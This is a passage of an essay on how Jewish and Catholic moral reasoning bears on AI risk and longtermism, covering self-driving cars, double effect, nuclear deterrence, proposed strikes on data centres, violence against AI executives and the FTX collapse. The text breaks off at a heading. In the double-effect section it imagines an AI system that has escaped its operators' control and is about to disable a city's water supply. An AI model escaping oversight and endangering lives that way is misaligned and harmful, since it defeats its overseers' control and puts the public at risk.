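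Israel Lipschutz, a nineteenth-century commentator, allowed inoculation against smallpox although he put the chance of catching the disease from it at one in a thousand. Yona Reiss, who heads the rabbinical court in Chicago, uses this ruling to argue that self-driving cars are permissible. A car may occasionally kill someone who would otherwise have lived, but the technology should greatly reduce the 1.25 million deaths a year that the World Health Organization attributes to road accidents.

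How to program the car for an emergency is more contentious. Jachter reports that Bleich, who would not let a driver swerve, does let a programmer instruct the car in advance to save the most lives. Bleich relies on a rule about floods. Once water is in a man's field, he may not divert it into his neighbour's, but he may build a barrier beforehand, even though the water will then flow next door. Researchers at an institute that Asher Weiss leads give a different reason, that a programmer never looks at actual people, only at a "statistical man" whose chance of staying alive the program improves. Reiss objects that if it is forbidden to send the water next door, it should be forbidden to set up a device that will do so automatically. Even Bleich won't let the programmer send the car over a cliff with its owner inside to spare a busload of passengers.

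Pruss (2022), a Christian philosopher, considers the view that intentional killing is wrong however many people it saves, but that exposing someone to a deadly danger is permissible if enough people benefit. This view would explain part of the disagreement. The programmer exposes pedestrians to a danger without choosing a victim, though Reiss could reply that the car will select one for the programmer.

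Rabbis have also discussed AI more broadly. In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, Nevins (2019) asks which principles of Jewish law should apply to the conduct of machines, and whether Jews are liable for what machines do on their behalf. His fellow Conservative rabbis approved the ruling by 18 votes to none. Its questions about how machines should behave are separate from the question of how much a community should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe when the same money would save people from malaria.

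The argument from the "statistical man" comes nearest to it. Suppose six pedestrians don't know where they will be standing when a car goes out of control and heads for five of them. If the car swerves towards the one, each of the six has five chances in six of living, and if it keeps straight on, each has one in six. All six would choose the rule that saves the greater number. Taurek accepted something similar for a coastguard captain who goes to the crowded end of an island when a volcano erupts. The islanders could all have agreed to that policy before any of them knew which end they would be on.

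The donor cannot say this to the thousand. Nobody can name them either, since a malaria charity doesn't know which children its nets will save. But each of them would be giving up certain rescue for one chance in 100 million of escaping extinction, and would refuse. They would agree to the second option only if they might turn out to be anybody in all of history, including people who will never live unless the donor chooses it. Bleich's programmer has no such people to consider, because his pedestrians exist whichever rule he writes.

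## Whether an estimate of catastrophe can permit forbidden acts

Riedener imagines a case in which killing one innocent scientist would save a billion lives in expectation. The stakes are higher than in any of the rabbis' cases, but Catholic teaching still forbids the killing. Catholics usually cite Romans 3:8, where Paul calls it slander to claim that Christians say "Let us do evil, that good may come".

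### Absolutes and their logic

In sections 71 to 83 of the encyclical *Veritatis Splendor*, John Paul II (1993) defends moral absolutes against consequentialism and the proportionalism that McCormick advocated. He agrees that results and motives matter, but he holds that the morality of an act depends first on its object, meaning what the person deliberately chooses to do. If the object is bad enough, no purpose can redeem the act. His examples include murder, genocide, torture, slavery and arbitrary imprisonment. He adds that nobody could work out all the good and bad consequences of an act.

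These absolutes cannot conflict with one another, because all of them are prohibitions. Circumstances can stop a person from doing good, but she can always refrain from a forbidden act, even if she dies as a result. A duty to prevent extinction requires action, so it does not bind when the only available means is forbidden. Grisez, in *Veritatis Splendor. Revealed truth vs. dissent*, thinks that without such prohibitions no human right would be inviolable.

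### Double effect in one case

The prohibition on killing covers intentional killing. Aquinas argued that a man may defend himself with force that kills his attacker, provided that he means to save his own life and not to take the other's. Later writers developed this into the doctrine of double effect, and nineteenth-century manuals for confessors gave it four conditions:

1. The act is good, or at least neutral, in itself.
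2. The person intends only the good effect.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good is weighty enough to justify accepting the harm.

Suppose an AI system has escaped its operators' control and is about to disable a city's water supply, which would kill thousands. Officials can stop it only by cutting off electricity to one district, where three patients depend on ventilators and nobody can reach them in time. Cutting off electricity is morally neutral in itself. The officials intend only to stop the AI system, and they would be glad if the patients survived. The patients' deaths do nothing to stop the system, and protecting the water supply saves thousands of people. The officials may therefore cut the power.

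Now suppose the machine will stop only if a sensor stops detecting an engineer's heartbeat. Killing him would save the same city with one death instead of three, but the officials are not permitted to do it, because his death would be their means of saving the city.

The probability of catastrophe matters only to the fourth condition, which requires a proportionate reason. But longtermist estimates of the benefit can be large enough to meet that condition even when the harm is enormous. On Riedener's figures, a national power cut that killed 10 million people and lowered the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would save, in expectation, a hundred times as many lives as it took. EWTN's *The Erroneous Moral Theories of Consequentialism and Proportionalism* correctly distinguishes asking for a proportionate reason from proportionalism, which lets a good enough result justify an act that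 the first three conditions exclude. That distinction doesn't limit how much harm people may accept as a side effect.

In a passage quoted in Aquinas Online's *Double-Effect*, Aquinas says self-defence becomes unlawful when it is out of proportion to its end, as when a man uses more violence than he needs. By this standard, the officials would have to show that no smaller power cut would work. Under Grisez's test of fairness, they would also have to be willing to cut the power if their own children were on the ventilators.

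Weiss (2017) reads Aquinas much more strictly, as forbidding people to cause the death of innocents even when they foresee it without intending it. On that reading, the officials must leave the power on. Few governments could defend a city under such a rule, and most Catholic moralists do not accept it.

### The precedent of nuclear deterrence

The nearest precedent is the Catholic argument over nuclear weapons, in which defenders of a possibly forbidden policy also appealed to survival. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), Finnis, Boyle and Grisez concluded that the West had to give up its deterrent at once, whatever the Soviet Union did. They were not pacifists and had no illusions about Soviet rule. Hanink, in *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To*, a sympathetic review, sets out their reasoning:

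1. Nobody may intentionally kill innocent people.
2. Nobody may intend what nobody may do.
3. An intention to do something only if certain conditions arise is still an intention.
4. Western deterrence includes an intention to kill innocent people if the Soviet Union attacks.
5. So nobody may maintain or support the deterrent.

The fourth step is a claim of fact. Finnis, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Christian Vocation*, identifies two threats in American policy, one to destroy a Soviet city if the Soviets destroyed a Western one, and the other to devastate Soviet society if the West had already lost everything. Officials told the American bishops that they did not target civilians "as such". Finnis answers that the aiming point doesn't determine what an attacker intends. At Hiroshima the planners aimed near an army camp, but they killed the inhabitants to shock Japan into surrender. He argues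 that in a final retaliation the West would have nothing left to defend, so it would be killing people only because they were Soviet.

The conditional intention to retaliate is the most disputed part. Its defenders point out that governments threaten retaliation so that they will never have to carry it out. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez compare these governments to a bank robber who takes a hostage. He doesn't want to shoot her and expects he won't have to, but they argue that if he is ready to shoot when the guards move, he already has a murderer's will.

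Finnis argues that most participants in the threat cannot be bluffing, even if a president has privately decided never to launch. Legislators approve the funding and engineers arm the missiles, but they have no part in the final decision. They can only help to make the threat real or refuse to help.

The three accept that the West has a serious duty to defend its freedom, and they doubt that it could do so without nuclear weapons. But they argue that there may be no permissible way to fulfill a duty. Doctors ought to care for patients with failing kidneys, but they may not take organs from healthy people, even if that is the patients' only hope.

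They also attack the claim that keeping the deterrent is the lesser evil. One consequentialist argues that the West should keep its weapons because giving them up would bring Soviet domination. Another argues that it should give them up because an accident or escalation will eventually happen, nuclear winter might end humanity, and democracy is more likely to survive Soviet rule than nuclear war. The three think no neutral measure could decide between these arguments. Longtermists face a similar disagreement, since permanent tyranny and extinction both count as existential catastrophes in Bostrom's sense. A longtermist would try to settle it by estimating how likely each outcome was and how long the tyranny would last, but the three refused to let any such estimate decide the matter. Grisez had already argued, in *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, that no bad result of dismantling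 the deterrent could justify keeping it.

### What other Catholics replied

Pope John Paul II told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards disarmament. The American bishops repeated this judgement in *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), while insisting that the intentional killing of non-combatants is always wrong. Finnis and his colleagues correctly noted that the pope had not approved any intention to destroy cities, but this leaves unclear what kind of deterrence he was accepting.

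Michael Novak argued that deterrence changes what "intention" means, because those who maintain it intend to use the weapons "only in order not to use them". But a bank robber could say the same of his gun. The Jesuit John Langan had a better reply. He kept the absolute prohibition on killing innocent people but allowed exceptions to the rule against intending to kill them, since a threat may protect the innocent. This preserves the prohibition but has a serious drawback, because missile crews must still be ready, if the threat fails, to commit the act that Langan forbids.

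In Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No*, George Weigel attacked the book's account of the consequences. He thought American disarmament would probably lead the Soviet Union to attack China with nuclear weapons, killing millions, so the three could not even claim to have ended the nuclear danger. He also compared disarming governments to the politicians who appeased Hitler and shared the blame for what followed. His comparison shows that people can be responsible for harms they fail to prevent. The three could accept this, but they denied that such responsibility could make it right to threaten murder.

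Outside the Church, McMahan rejects the argument from conditional intention in *Deterrence and Deontology*, although he thinks there are strong moral objections to deterrence.

Popes have since moved towards the book's conclusion. In 2017, Francis condemned the threat of nuclear weapons and even their possession, but he cited the risk of accidental detonation. Tollefsen (2022), in *The Problem with Nuclear Deterrence*, observes that this reason is more prudential than the book's. Leo XIV writes in the preface to a 2026 collection of his speeches that peace comes from disarmament, not atomic weapons, according to Infobae's *El papa León hace un llamado al desarme nuclear* (2026).

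### Three proposals about AI

None of the authors of the following proposals bases them on Catholic doctrine, and no Catholic authority appears to have ruled on them.

In a 2023 article for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems. He said governments, rather than individuals, should enforce it, if necessary by bombing a data centre that broke the ban, even at some risk of war.

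Destroying computers is not intrinsically evil, and if night staff died in a strike on them, their deaths could be a side effect. If a government timed the strike to kill the engineers who could rebuild the system, it would be using their deaths as a means. It could defend this only by treating the engineers as combatants. Hanink defines the innocent as those who do not directly contribute to wrongful aggression, and it is hard to call an engineer an aggressor if she sincerely thinks her system is safe.

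The strike would also have to meet the criteria for going to war, which Tollefsen lists as just cause, right intent, competent authority, a real chance of success, the exhaustion of peaceful alternatives, and benefits proportionate to the harm. A treaty body might have competent authority over states that had signed the treaty. Anews' *Pope Leo XIV urges world to break ‘ideological and economic chains’* (2026) reports that Leo XIV wants international bodies able to intervene effectively to restore justice, which gives the idea some papal support. Just cause is harder to establish, because the offending state has built something dangerous but has not attacked anyone. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo calls just war theory "outdated" and demands more rigorous constraints, according to Angelus News' *Pope Leo* (2026), so he is unlikely to relax this requirement because of an estimate of catastrophe.

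Finnis also held that citizens may not support even a good policy if it depends on the nuclear deterrent. If the data centre belonged to a nuclear-armed state, the attackers would probably rely on their own nuclear threat to prevent retaliation. On his view, the strike would then be forbidden even if it killed nobody.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) considers the possibility that a future technology will make it easy for a few people to destroy civilisation. He argues that the world might then need extremely effective preventive policing, which could involve watching everybody all the time, and global governance strong enough to stop reckless states. He discusses the danger of despotism and doesn't recommend building such a system now.

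Moral absolutes rule out only some of this surveillance and preventive policing. Surveillance is not on John Paul's list of intrinsic evils, and police who stop a man assembling a weapon of mass destruction do nothing wrong. But if they imprisoned someone who had planned nothing, because a program classified people like him as dangerous, they would be committing the arbitrary imprisonment that John Paul condemns. The objection to constant monitoring has to rest on other parts of Catholic teaching, such as subsidiarity, and on the prospect of a tyranny having such tools.

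*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, draws directly on the nuclear precedent. It describes a standoff in which each great power threatens to sabotage the others' AI projects to deter them from seizing a decisive lead. The sabotage would begin with cyberattacks and escalate, if necessary, to attacks on data centres.

This is also a conditional intention, but here a state threatens to damage machines. If it may carry out the sabotage, it may threaten it, so the book's second step gives no reason to condemn the threat. A Catholic can therefore reject city-swapping and still accept this kind of deterrence, provided that each threatened act would be permissible to carry out. A threat to poison a rival's researchers would fail that test, and so would a threat to attack a power grid to make civilians suffer until their government gave way. As with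 Yudkowsky's treaty, the danger lies in what happens if the rival retaliates, because a nuclear power's last available threat is the one that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez condemned.

### Public force and private violence

Aquinas reserves intentional killing to people who hold public authority and act for the common good, such as soldiers and officers of a court. Grisez came to think that even public authorities may cause death only as a side effect of preventing some grave evil, according to Catholic Bridge's *Governmental Killing*. On either view, a private citizen may not kill a person because of what that person's company might one day build.

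The question has arisen in practice. Thubron, in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity*, reports that the 20-year-old arrested after the April 2026 attack on Altman's house was carrying a document about humanity's "impending extinction" that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. He had also threatened to burn down OpenAI's offices. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*), and his lawyer and parents describe a severe mental health crisis (The News International, *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*).

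Two groups that campaign against AI development condemned the violence. PauseAI said it exists to offer a peaceful and democratic way to act on such fears. In The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads*, an AFP report, a co-founder of Stop AI says that "Violence will not help" and that its moderators had told the suspect that discussing violence would get him banned. Critics quoted in the same report blame talk of extinction for radicalising people. The report quotes no religious leader, but in September 2026 Leo XIV told reporters that experts' concerns about AI risk deserved to be taken seriously, according to IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026).

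The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, a hostile commentary, asks what moral framework allows people who expect extinction to do no more than write articles. Moral absolutes are one. Someone can think that a company is likely to kill everyone and still hold that nobody may murder its chief executive. A strict expected-value reasoner can also condemn the murder, but only for its effects. On Riedener's figures, the killing would be justified if it lowered the net risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million billion, and nobody can measure an effect that small. She will probably say that terrorism discredits the cause and makes governments less willing to listen. That is very likely true, but it would not restrain someone convinced that his own case was different.

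People who refuse violence can still break some laws. Finnis thought that protesters could rightly trespass at nuclear bases to bear witness against the deterrent, if they were open and non-violent and accepted the legal penalty. He considered significant destruction unwarranted when it had so little prospect of success. A believer who judged a particular AI project to be gravely wrong could apply the same standard to a protest at the company's site.

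### If the stakes are extinction

Many people accept moral absolutes but make exceptions for extreme catastrophes. According to threshold deontology, it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to save two or ten, but the prohibition no longer applies once enough lives are at stake. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political theorist Michael Walzer defended a version of this view for what he called a supreme emergency, such as the Nazi assault on Britain. He thought that leaders could then order the bombing of German cities, although those who did the bombing would still bear guilt.

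The reviewer of the 1987 book in the New York Review of Books finds Walzer's view "immensely persuasive" but disagrees with it. The reviewer argues that Walzer accepts consequentialism for one special case, so the exception fails if consequentialism is false. The reviewer also thinks it is "intellectual suicide" to tell someone that an act is wrong but that he has to do it.

The first of these arguments is too quick, because a person can deny the consequentialist claim that results always decide what is right and still hold that they decide it when they are terrible enough. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez have a better argument. They claim that basic goods have no common measure, in which case nobody could say when results were terrible enough. But that claim is weakest when the choice is between saving some lives and saving others.

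A stronger answer is that a tiny change in probability can meet the threshold if lives are counted in expectation. Suppose the threshold is a million expected lives. With 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, an act that lowered the risk of extinction by one in 100 billion would reach it. Almost any decision about AI could then justify killing somebody, and the prohibition would protect nobody in the cases where people most wanted to break it. Raising the threshold to a billion lives would only raise the required reduction in risk to one in 100 million.

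Threshold deontologists, who allow otherwise forbidden acts to prevent a large enough catastrophe, can require near certainty both that the catastrophe will happen otherwise and that the act will prevent it. But the expert surveys behind the longtermist case report probabilities far short of certainty, and nobody can show that one killing would avert a catastrophe. So the only workable form of threshold deontology now forbids violence over AI, as Catholic doctrine does.

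The two views still differ on the imaginary case where the killing would certainly save the world. There the absolutist has to let everyone die, including the person she refused to kill. Finnis can accept this because he believes that a choice to respect life helps to build the kingdom of God, and lasts in it, even when people judging by worldly wisdom see only the greater evil. Someone without that hope can still hold to the absolute prohibition, but has to accept that refusing to kill may save nobody.

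## What religious commentators concluded from the collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried committed fraud while he was funding longtermist work, so many religious writers treated his downfall as a test of expected-value reasoning. His case was real, unlike the thought experiment in which a scientist's death would save a billion people.

### The fraud and the case

Bankman-Fried was studying at MIT and hoping to work on animal welfare when William MacAskill persuaded him to get rich and give the money away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". He worked for a time at the Centre for Effective Altruism, then founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours once introduced him to its podcast listeners as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, but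 has since withdrawn its endorsement. His FTX Future Fund aimed to give at least $100 million a year, according to Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, and MacAskill was its main ethics adviser. Bankman-Fried's causes included artificial intelligence and pandemic prevention.

At the start of November 2022, FTX was worth $32 billion on paper. On 11 November it filed for bankruptcy, owing about $8 billion. Bankman-Fried had moved customers' deposits to Alameda. A jury convicted him on seven counts in November 2023, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. An appeals court unanimously upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026 (Reuters, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*, 2026). He has since asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the government has until 16 November to respond (EconoTimes, *Bankman-Fried’s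 $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts*, 2026). He has also applied to President Trump for a pardon.

### Double or nothing

In an interview that the economist Tyler Cowen released in March 2022, eight months before the collapse, Bankman-Fried said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about its expected value. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51 per cent chance of gaining a second Earth somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance of everything disappearing. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Cowen reprinted the game after Bankman-Fried's sentencing in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen 2024).

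Bankman-Fried accepted the bet, and repeated bets too, on the sole assumption that the two Earths could not affect each other. Otherwise, he said, people might have settled the second one anyway, and the prize would not really be double.

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02:

| Rounds played | Earths if the player wins every round | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
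|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00014% | 1.49 |

After ten rounds the expected value is 22 per cent higher than at the start, and the chance that anyone is alive is about one in 840. The expected value rises only because the unlikely outcome in which people survive contains 1,024 Earths. Another round always has a higher expected value than stopping, so a risk-neutral player never stops and is therefore certain to destroy everything.

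A longtermist doesn't have to accept the game. Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe forbids even the first round, which adds a 49 per cent risk of extinction. The donor's second option is also very different from the game, because it leaves the thousand without rescue but puts nobody else in danger. But someone who relies on expected value alone, and values a second Earth as much as the first, has to accept the game.

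Bankman-Fried's attitude to money had a more ordinary defence. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* repeats an argument that 80,000 Hours had made on its podcast about choosing between $1 billion for certain and a 10 per cent chance of $15 billion. On this argument, a person who will spend the money on himself should take the billion, because he soon runs out of useful things to buy, but a donor can reasonably gamble, because he can always find more people to help. That is good advice for a small donor among thousands, but it was bad advice for a man who provided so much of a field's money, because his losses were also the field's. When FTX failed, the grants that the Future Fund had pledged disappeared.

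Being willing to take big risks doesn't make someone a thief, however. At the sentencing, Kaplan said Bankman-Fried was willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth, and also that the funds "were not his to use". The second remark describes the crime, since he could have taken the same risks with his own money without breaking the law.

### Whether the theory led to the theft

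Several Christian commentators think the fraud at FTX followed from the ethics of effective altruism. *Effective Compassion vs. Effective Altruism* (Stonestreet and Baer 2023), by two evangelical broadcasters, traces it to the movement's roots in utilitarianism, a view in which "a good end justifies any means". In *Will the 'effective altruism' movement go up in smoke along with FTX?*, MercatorNet's editor, Michael Cook, calls Bankman-Fried a "utilitarian paragon" and hopes that utilitarianism will lose its standing as a spiritual guide. Dorf on Law's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the thread that runs from effective altruism to libertarianism* (2023) makes a secular version of the claim. It argues that Bankman-Fried was a sincere altruist who broke the law to have more to give, and that effective altruists can see no contradiction in this.

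None of the religious commentators does the calculation, but it supports their conclusions. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives in expectation, even on their smallest figure for the future population. At that rate, $8 billion would save 8 billion lives, against an average loss of $8,000 to each of a million creditors. Even if the thief expected a 99% chance of being caught and achieving nothing, the theft would still save 80 million lives in expectation. Someone calculating carefully would subtract the damage that a scandal does to the cause and note that the first billion dollars probably does more good than the eighth, but their case against stealing would still depend on those corrections.

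The sum works only if no act is ruled out in advance, and Greaves and MacAskill don't assume that. There is also little sign that Bankman-Fried reasoned this way. At his trial he denied stealing the money and did not argue that a good cause justified taking it. Kaplan said that Alameda had spent customer funds on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas. Some of that spending may have been meant to do good eventually, but going by Greaves and MacAskill's table, $8 billion would do more good elsewhere.

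Cook's evidence is weaker than he thinks. Peter Singer asks people to keep the usual rules against stealing, cheating, hurting and killing, and then do more. Cook quotes his remark that obeying those rules "is not enough" as an admission that his ethics offers no compass for personal conduct. A better quotation for Cook's purpose appears in a secular essay, *Ineffective altruism* (Malik 2023). Singer has argued that, from a strictly consequentialist perspective, some guards at Auschwitz were plausibly not acting wrongly, because more brutal men might have replaced them. Malik supposes that most effective altruists would reject such arguments, and says that by doing so they concede that morality is more than adding up numbers.

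### A rule that can be outweighed

Other writers claim only that expected-value reasoning turns the rule against lying and theft into one consideration among others, which a person under pressure can find reasons to set aside. They don't say that it recommends fraud.

Maaike Harmsen, a Dutch Reformed theologian, writes in Christianity Today's *What Silicon Valley’s New Ethical Thinking Gets Right—and Wrong* (2024) that tunnel vision about distant goals "can often lend itself" to unethical methods in the short term. She also praises effective altruists for giving away a tenth of their income, and thinks their concern for the future corrects Christians who care only about evangelism. She wrongly says that MacAskill taught Bankman-Fried at Oxford.

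Public Discourse, an online journal that has published natural lawyers such as Robert George, likewise finds "a lot to commend" in effective altruism. It traces the core defect in some of the movement's thinking to its tie to utilitarianism, which doesn't always provide a way to recognize when the means or motives for doing good have become corrupt. Its best evidence is a tweet from one of the largest effective altruist donors, who wrote after the collapse that "we likely need to act a little more like deontologists and virtue ethicists" and praised clearly articulated rules. (Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results.) But the donor may still judge acts by their results and have concluded only that rules produce better ones, in which case he would have a reason to drop the rules if he came to think otherwise.

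Leah Libresco Sargeant, a Catholic writer, considers herself an effective altruist but objects to utilitarianism. On a 2023 podcast from the Christian magazine Plough, she describes a stranger who offers to feed a hundred million people if her host will step on a small picture of Jesus. She thinks the host should refuse, whereas a utilitarian would be open to a better offer. She calls this moral blackmail, because anyone who can control the consequences, or merely describe them persuasively, can make a utilitarian do anything. She believes some moral precepts hold regardless of the consequences, and that people's choices form their characters.

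She thinks the core of effective altruism is an experimental habit of mind, which Christians can adopt without accepting its utilitarianism. They can test whether bednets or cash help people more, and close charities that don't work. Her answer fits global health, where people can run trials, better than it fits the donor's choice. Nobody can run a trial on extinction, so longtermists must rely much more on the kind of reasoning she rejects.

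Moral blackmail describes Bankman-Fried's position quite well, except that he would have been blackmailing himself. He controlled the estimates of what his fortune would achieve and had strong reasons to make them large.

### Greed, or pride

Albert Mohler, the president of the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, gives the most traditional explanation, which is sin. In his daily commentary, *The Briefing* (Mohler 2023), he says that sinful people find ways around laws and regulators. He also says that sin divides people internally, and that in Bankman-Fried's case a brilliant mind lost touch with any conscience. He adds that most altruists like Bankman-Fried prefer using their money to giving it away, and points to the $31 million home in the Bahamas. In *An Open Letter to Sam Bankman-Fried* (Salzillo 2023), David Salzillo, a student at a Catholic college, writes that earning to give means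 satisfying one's greed and leaving the poor the crumbs. He wishes Bankman-Fried had listened to the Church Fathers, the theologians of Christianity's early centuries.

Mohler blames the theft on both Bankman-Fried's greed and the theory, and the two explanations are hard to reconcile. If Bankman-Fried was simply greedy, effective altruism was his disguise, and he could have used a different one. Yet Mohler also blames the utilitarianism of Bankman-Fried's parents, two Stanford law professors, and of the movement itself, which he calls "elective altruism" almost throughout. Both explanations could hold if the theory helped a greedy man justify the theft, but then it is only part of the cause, and nobody can say how large a part. Bernie Madoff, whose fraud Mohler mentions for comparison, did not rely on the theory.

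It is unclear how greedy Bankman-Fried was. Commonweal says he lived "relatively frugally" and committed over a billion dollars to longtermism, although many of those pledges were never fulfilled. He also gave his parents $10 million, which the FTX bankruptcy estate claims came from an account containing customer funds. His parents' lawyer denies this.

Pride explains the collapse of FTX better than greed does. In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the twilight of the 'Effective Altruists'*, the British theologian Theo Hobson accepts that Bankman-Fried wasn't in it for the money in the normal way. Hobson calls effective altruism "an ideology of hubris" that assumes educated people with money to spare are naturally good and has no idea of a struggle between good and evil. He writes that the rationalists forgot one source of risk, "themselves". A story that The Federalist (2023) takes from Michael Lewis's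 biography also suggests pride. Until he was ten, Bankman-Fried assumed that no adult really believed in God. When he learned that a classmate did, he concluded that the world could be completely wrong about something and he could be completely right. The Federalist uses the story to contrast Christian ethics with utilitarianism, but plenty of believers have drawn the same conclusion about their own judgment.

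### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill responded within days of the bankruptcy. He tweeted that if Bankman-Fried had lied and misused customer funds, "he betrayed me", along with his customers, employees and investors. The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* quotes his statement that deceiving or defrauding customers would go against the movement's principles. He pointed to passages in the movement's books, including his own, that reject the idea that the ends justify the means.

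He is right about the texts, and most of the religious critics don't mention them. Bankman-Fried's utilitarianism was stricter than MacAskill's books allow, and by The Federalist's account he took it from his parents before it led him to effective altruism, so he can hardly have learned it from MacAskill.

The reply is less relevant to how the movement behaved. Harmsen cites a report in *Time* that MacAskill and others ignored repeated warnings about Bankman-Fried, perhaps because heeding them would have meant giving up millions of dollars for their cause. If that is true, people whose books forbade fraud were slow to look for it in a man whose money could do so much good. They would not have broken their own rule, but they would have let the stakes affect how carefully they checked whether he was following it, as churches have done with generous benefactors.

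### What one case can show about a theory

*FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022), on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, asked whether the affair held any lessons for moral philosophers. One criminal can't refute a theory, since he may have misapplied or ignored it, and a theory that sometimes leads people astray could still be true. Showing that belief in expected value makes people more likely to commit fraud would require comparing many believers with similar people who reject it. That comparison would have to include the thousands of effective altruists who give away a tenth of their income and don't steal, as well as thefts by Christians. Commonweal itself mentions Pope Francis's struggle with decades of corruption in Vatican finances.

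Commonweal draws a lesson about the need for independent oversight. This is the lesson a single case can best support, because a board with the power to refuse would have hindered Bankman-Fried equally whether he was a thief or a sincere fanatic. John D. Rockefeller handed his foundation to an independent board almost immediately. The Future Fund kept a tight inner circle, and people could apply for some of its million-dollar grants in a day and have the money approved within two weeks. FTX had no better safeguards. The man who took it over in bankruptcy said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

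The collapse can also mislead the critics. Cook writes that ethics "is not the result of calculated consequences", but his evidence is a consequence, the injury of a million people. Bankman-Fried has told the Supreme Court that customers have their money back, with substantial interest. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) reports his complaint that the trial judge kept the jury from hearing that FTX had the assets to repay them. Someone who judges acts by their results has to take these claims seriously, and would have to think better of the fraud if they were true.

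Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* quotes the court's holding that he defrauded his customers as soon as he moved their money, however strongly he believed he might return it. The court was applying a statute, but a Catholic who accepts moral absolutes would judge the theft in the same way. If Alameda's bets had paid off, every customer could have withdrawn on demand, the profits would have gone to AI safety, and there would have been no scandal. On Sargeant's principles, Bankman-Fried would still have done the same wrong.

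## Prudence and precaution as alternatives to expected value

The rule against theft settles Bankman-Fried's case, but most decisions about AI involve nothing that Catholic teaching forbids outright. Neither releasing a powerful new system nor holding it back is wrong in itself, so someone has to choose without knowing what will happen. Catholics who don't want to choose by expected value have two alternatives. One is prudence, which Aquinas treats as the virtue of deciding well, not as timidity. The other is the precautionary principle, which popes adopted from environmental law.

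### How a prudent person decides

In the *Summa Theologica*, Aquinas defines prudence as right reason applied to action. A prudent person first takes counsel, finding out what she could do and what would probably follow. She then judges what she has found, and finally commands, which means putting the judgement into effect. Aquinas considers command the chief of these three acts, so someone who deliberates well and then does nothing has not been prudent.

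Aquinas lists eight parts of prudence, and four of them bear on risk. Memory matters because practical decisions depend on what happens in most cases, which people learn from experience. Foresight directs present actions to a future end. Circumspection means checking whether a generally good means suits the circumstances. Showing someone affection, for example, is usually a good way to win theirs, but not if they will take it for flattery. Caution is necessary because good and evil are mixed together in practical matters, and a person has to choose the good and avoid the evil. Aquinas also includes docility, the readiness to learn from others, because nobody can consider everything alone.

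None of this requires certainty. As in his advice about household savings, Aquinas thinks it is enough to know what usually happens.

His remarks on caution are a problem for anyone who wants to apply his ideas to AI. People can guard against evils that happen often, he writes, but rare and accidental evils are too many to guard against one by one. A prudent person can only prepare for surprises in general, so that they do her less harm. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody remembers it happening. Nor can anyone prepare to be harmed less by it. Bostrom has argued for a similar reason that humanity can't deal with existential risks by trial and error.

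A Thomist can answer that an AI catastrophe would differ from the accidents Aquinas has in mind, such as a tile falling from a roof, because engineers build these systems deliberately, some engineers warn of a specific danger, and smaller failures can show what a large one might look like. This answer covers only dangers for which there is some evidence, not those that are merely conceivable. Expected-value reasoning has no such limit, because it includes any outcome with a probability above zero.

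### Who has to prove what

The *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (2004), a summary by the Vatican's council for justice and peace, recommends precaution when officials face health or environmental risks and the scientific data are scarce or contradictory. The council offers guidelines rather than a fixed rule. Decisions should be temporary, open to revision as new facts emerge, and proportionate to measures already taken against other risks. Officials should decide transparently and compare the risks and benefits of every option, including doing nothing.

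In *Laudato si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment, Pope Francis asks what kind of world people will leave to later generations. He cites the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Francis goes further, arguing that if objective information suggests a project may do such damage, its promoters should halt or change it even without indisputable proof. They then have to show that it will not cause serious harm. He defends this partly on behalf of vulnerable people, who can rarely assemble conclusive evidence.

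Normally a project's opponents have to prove that it is dangerous, so the project goes ahead if the evidence is evenly balanced, but under Francis's rule it stops. The council's version favors neither side at the start and is much closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Both texts are about health and the environment, so applying them to AI extends them beyond their original subject.

### One launch, three procedures

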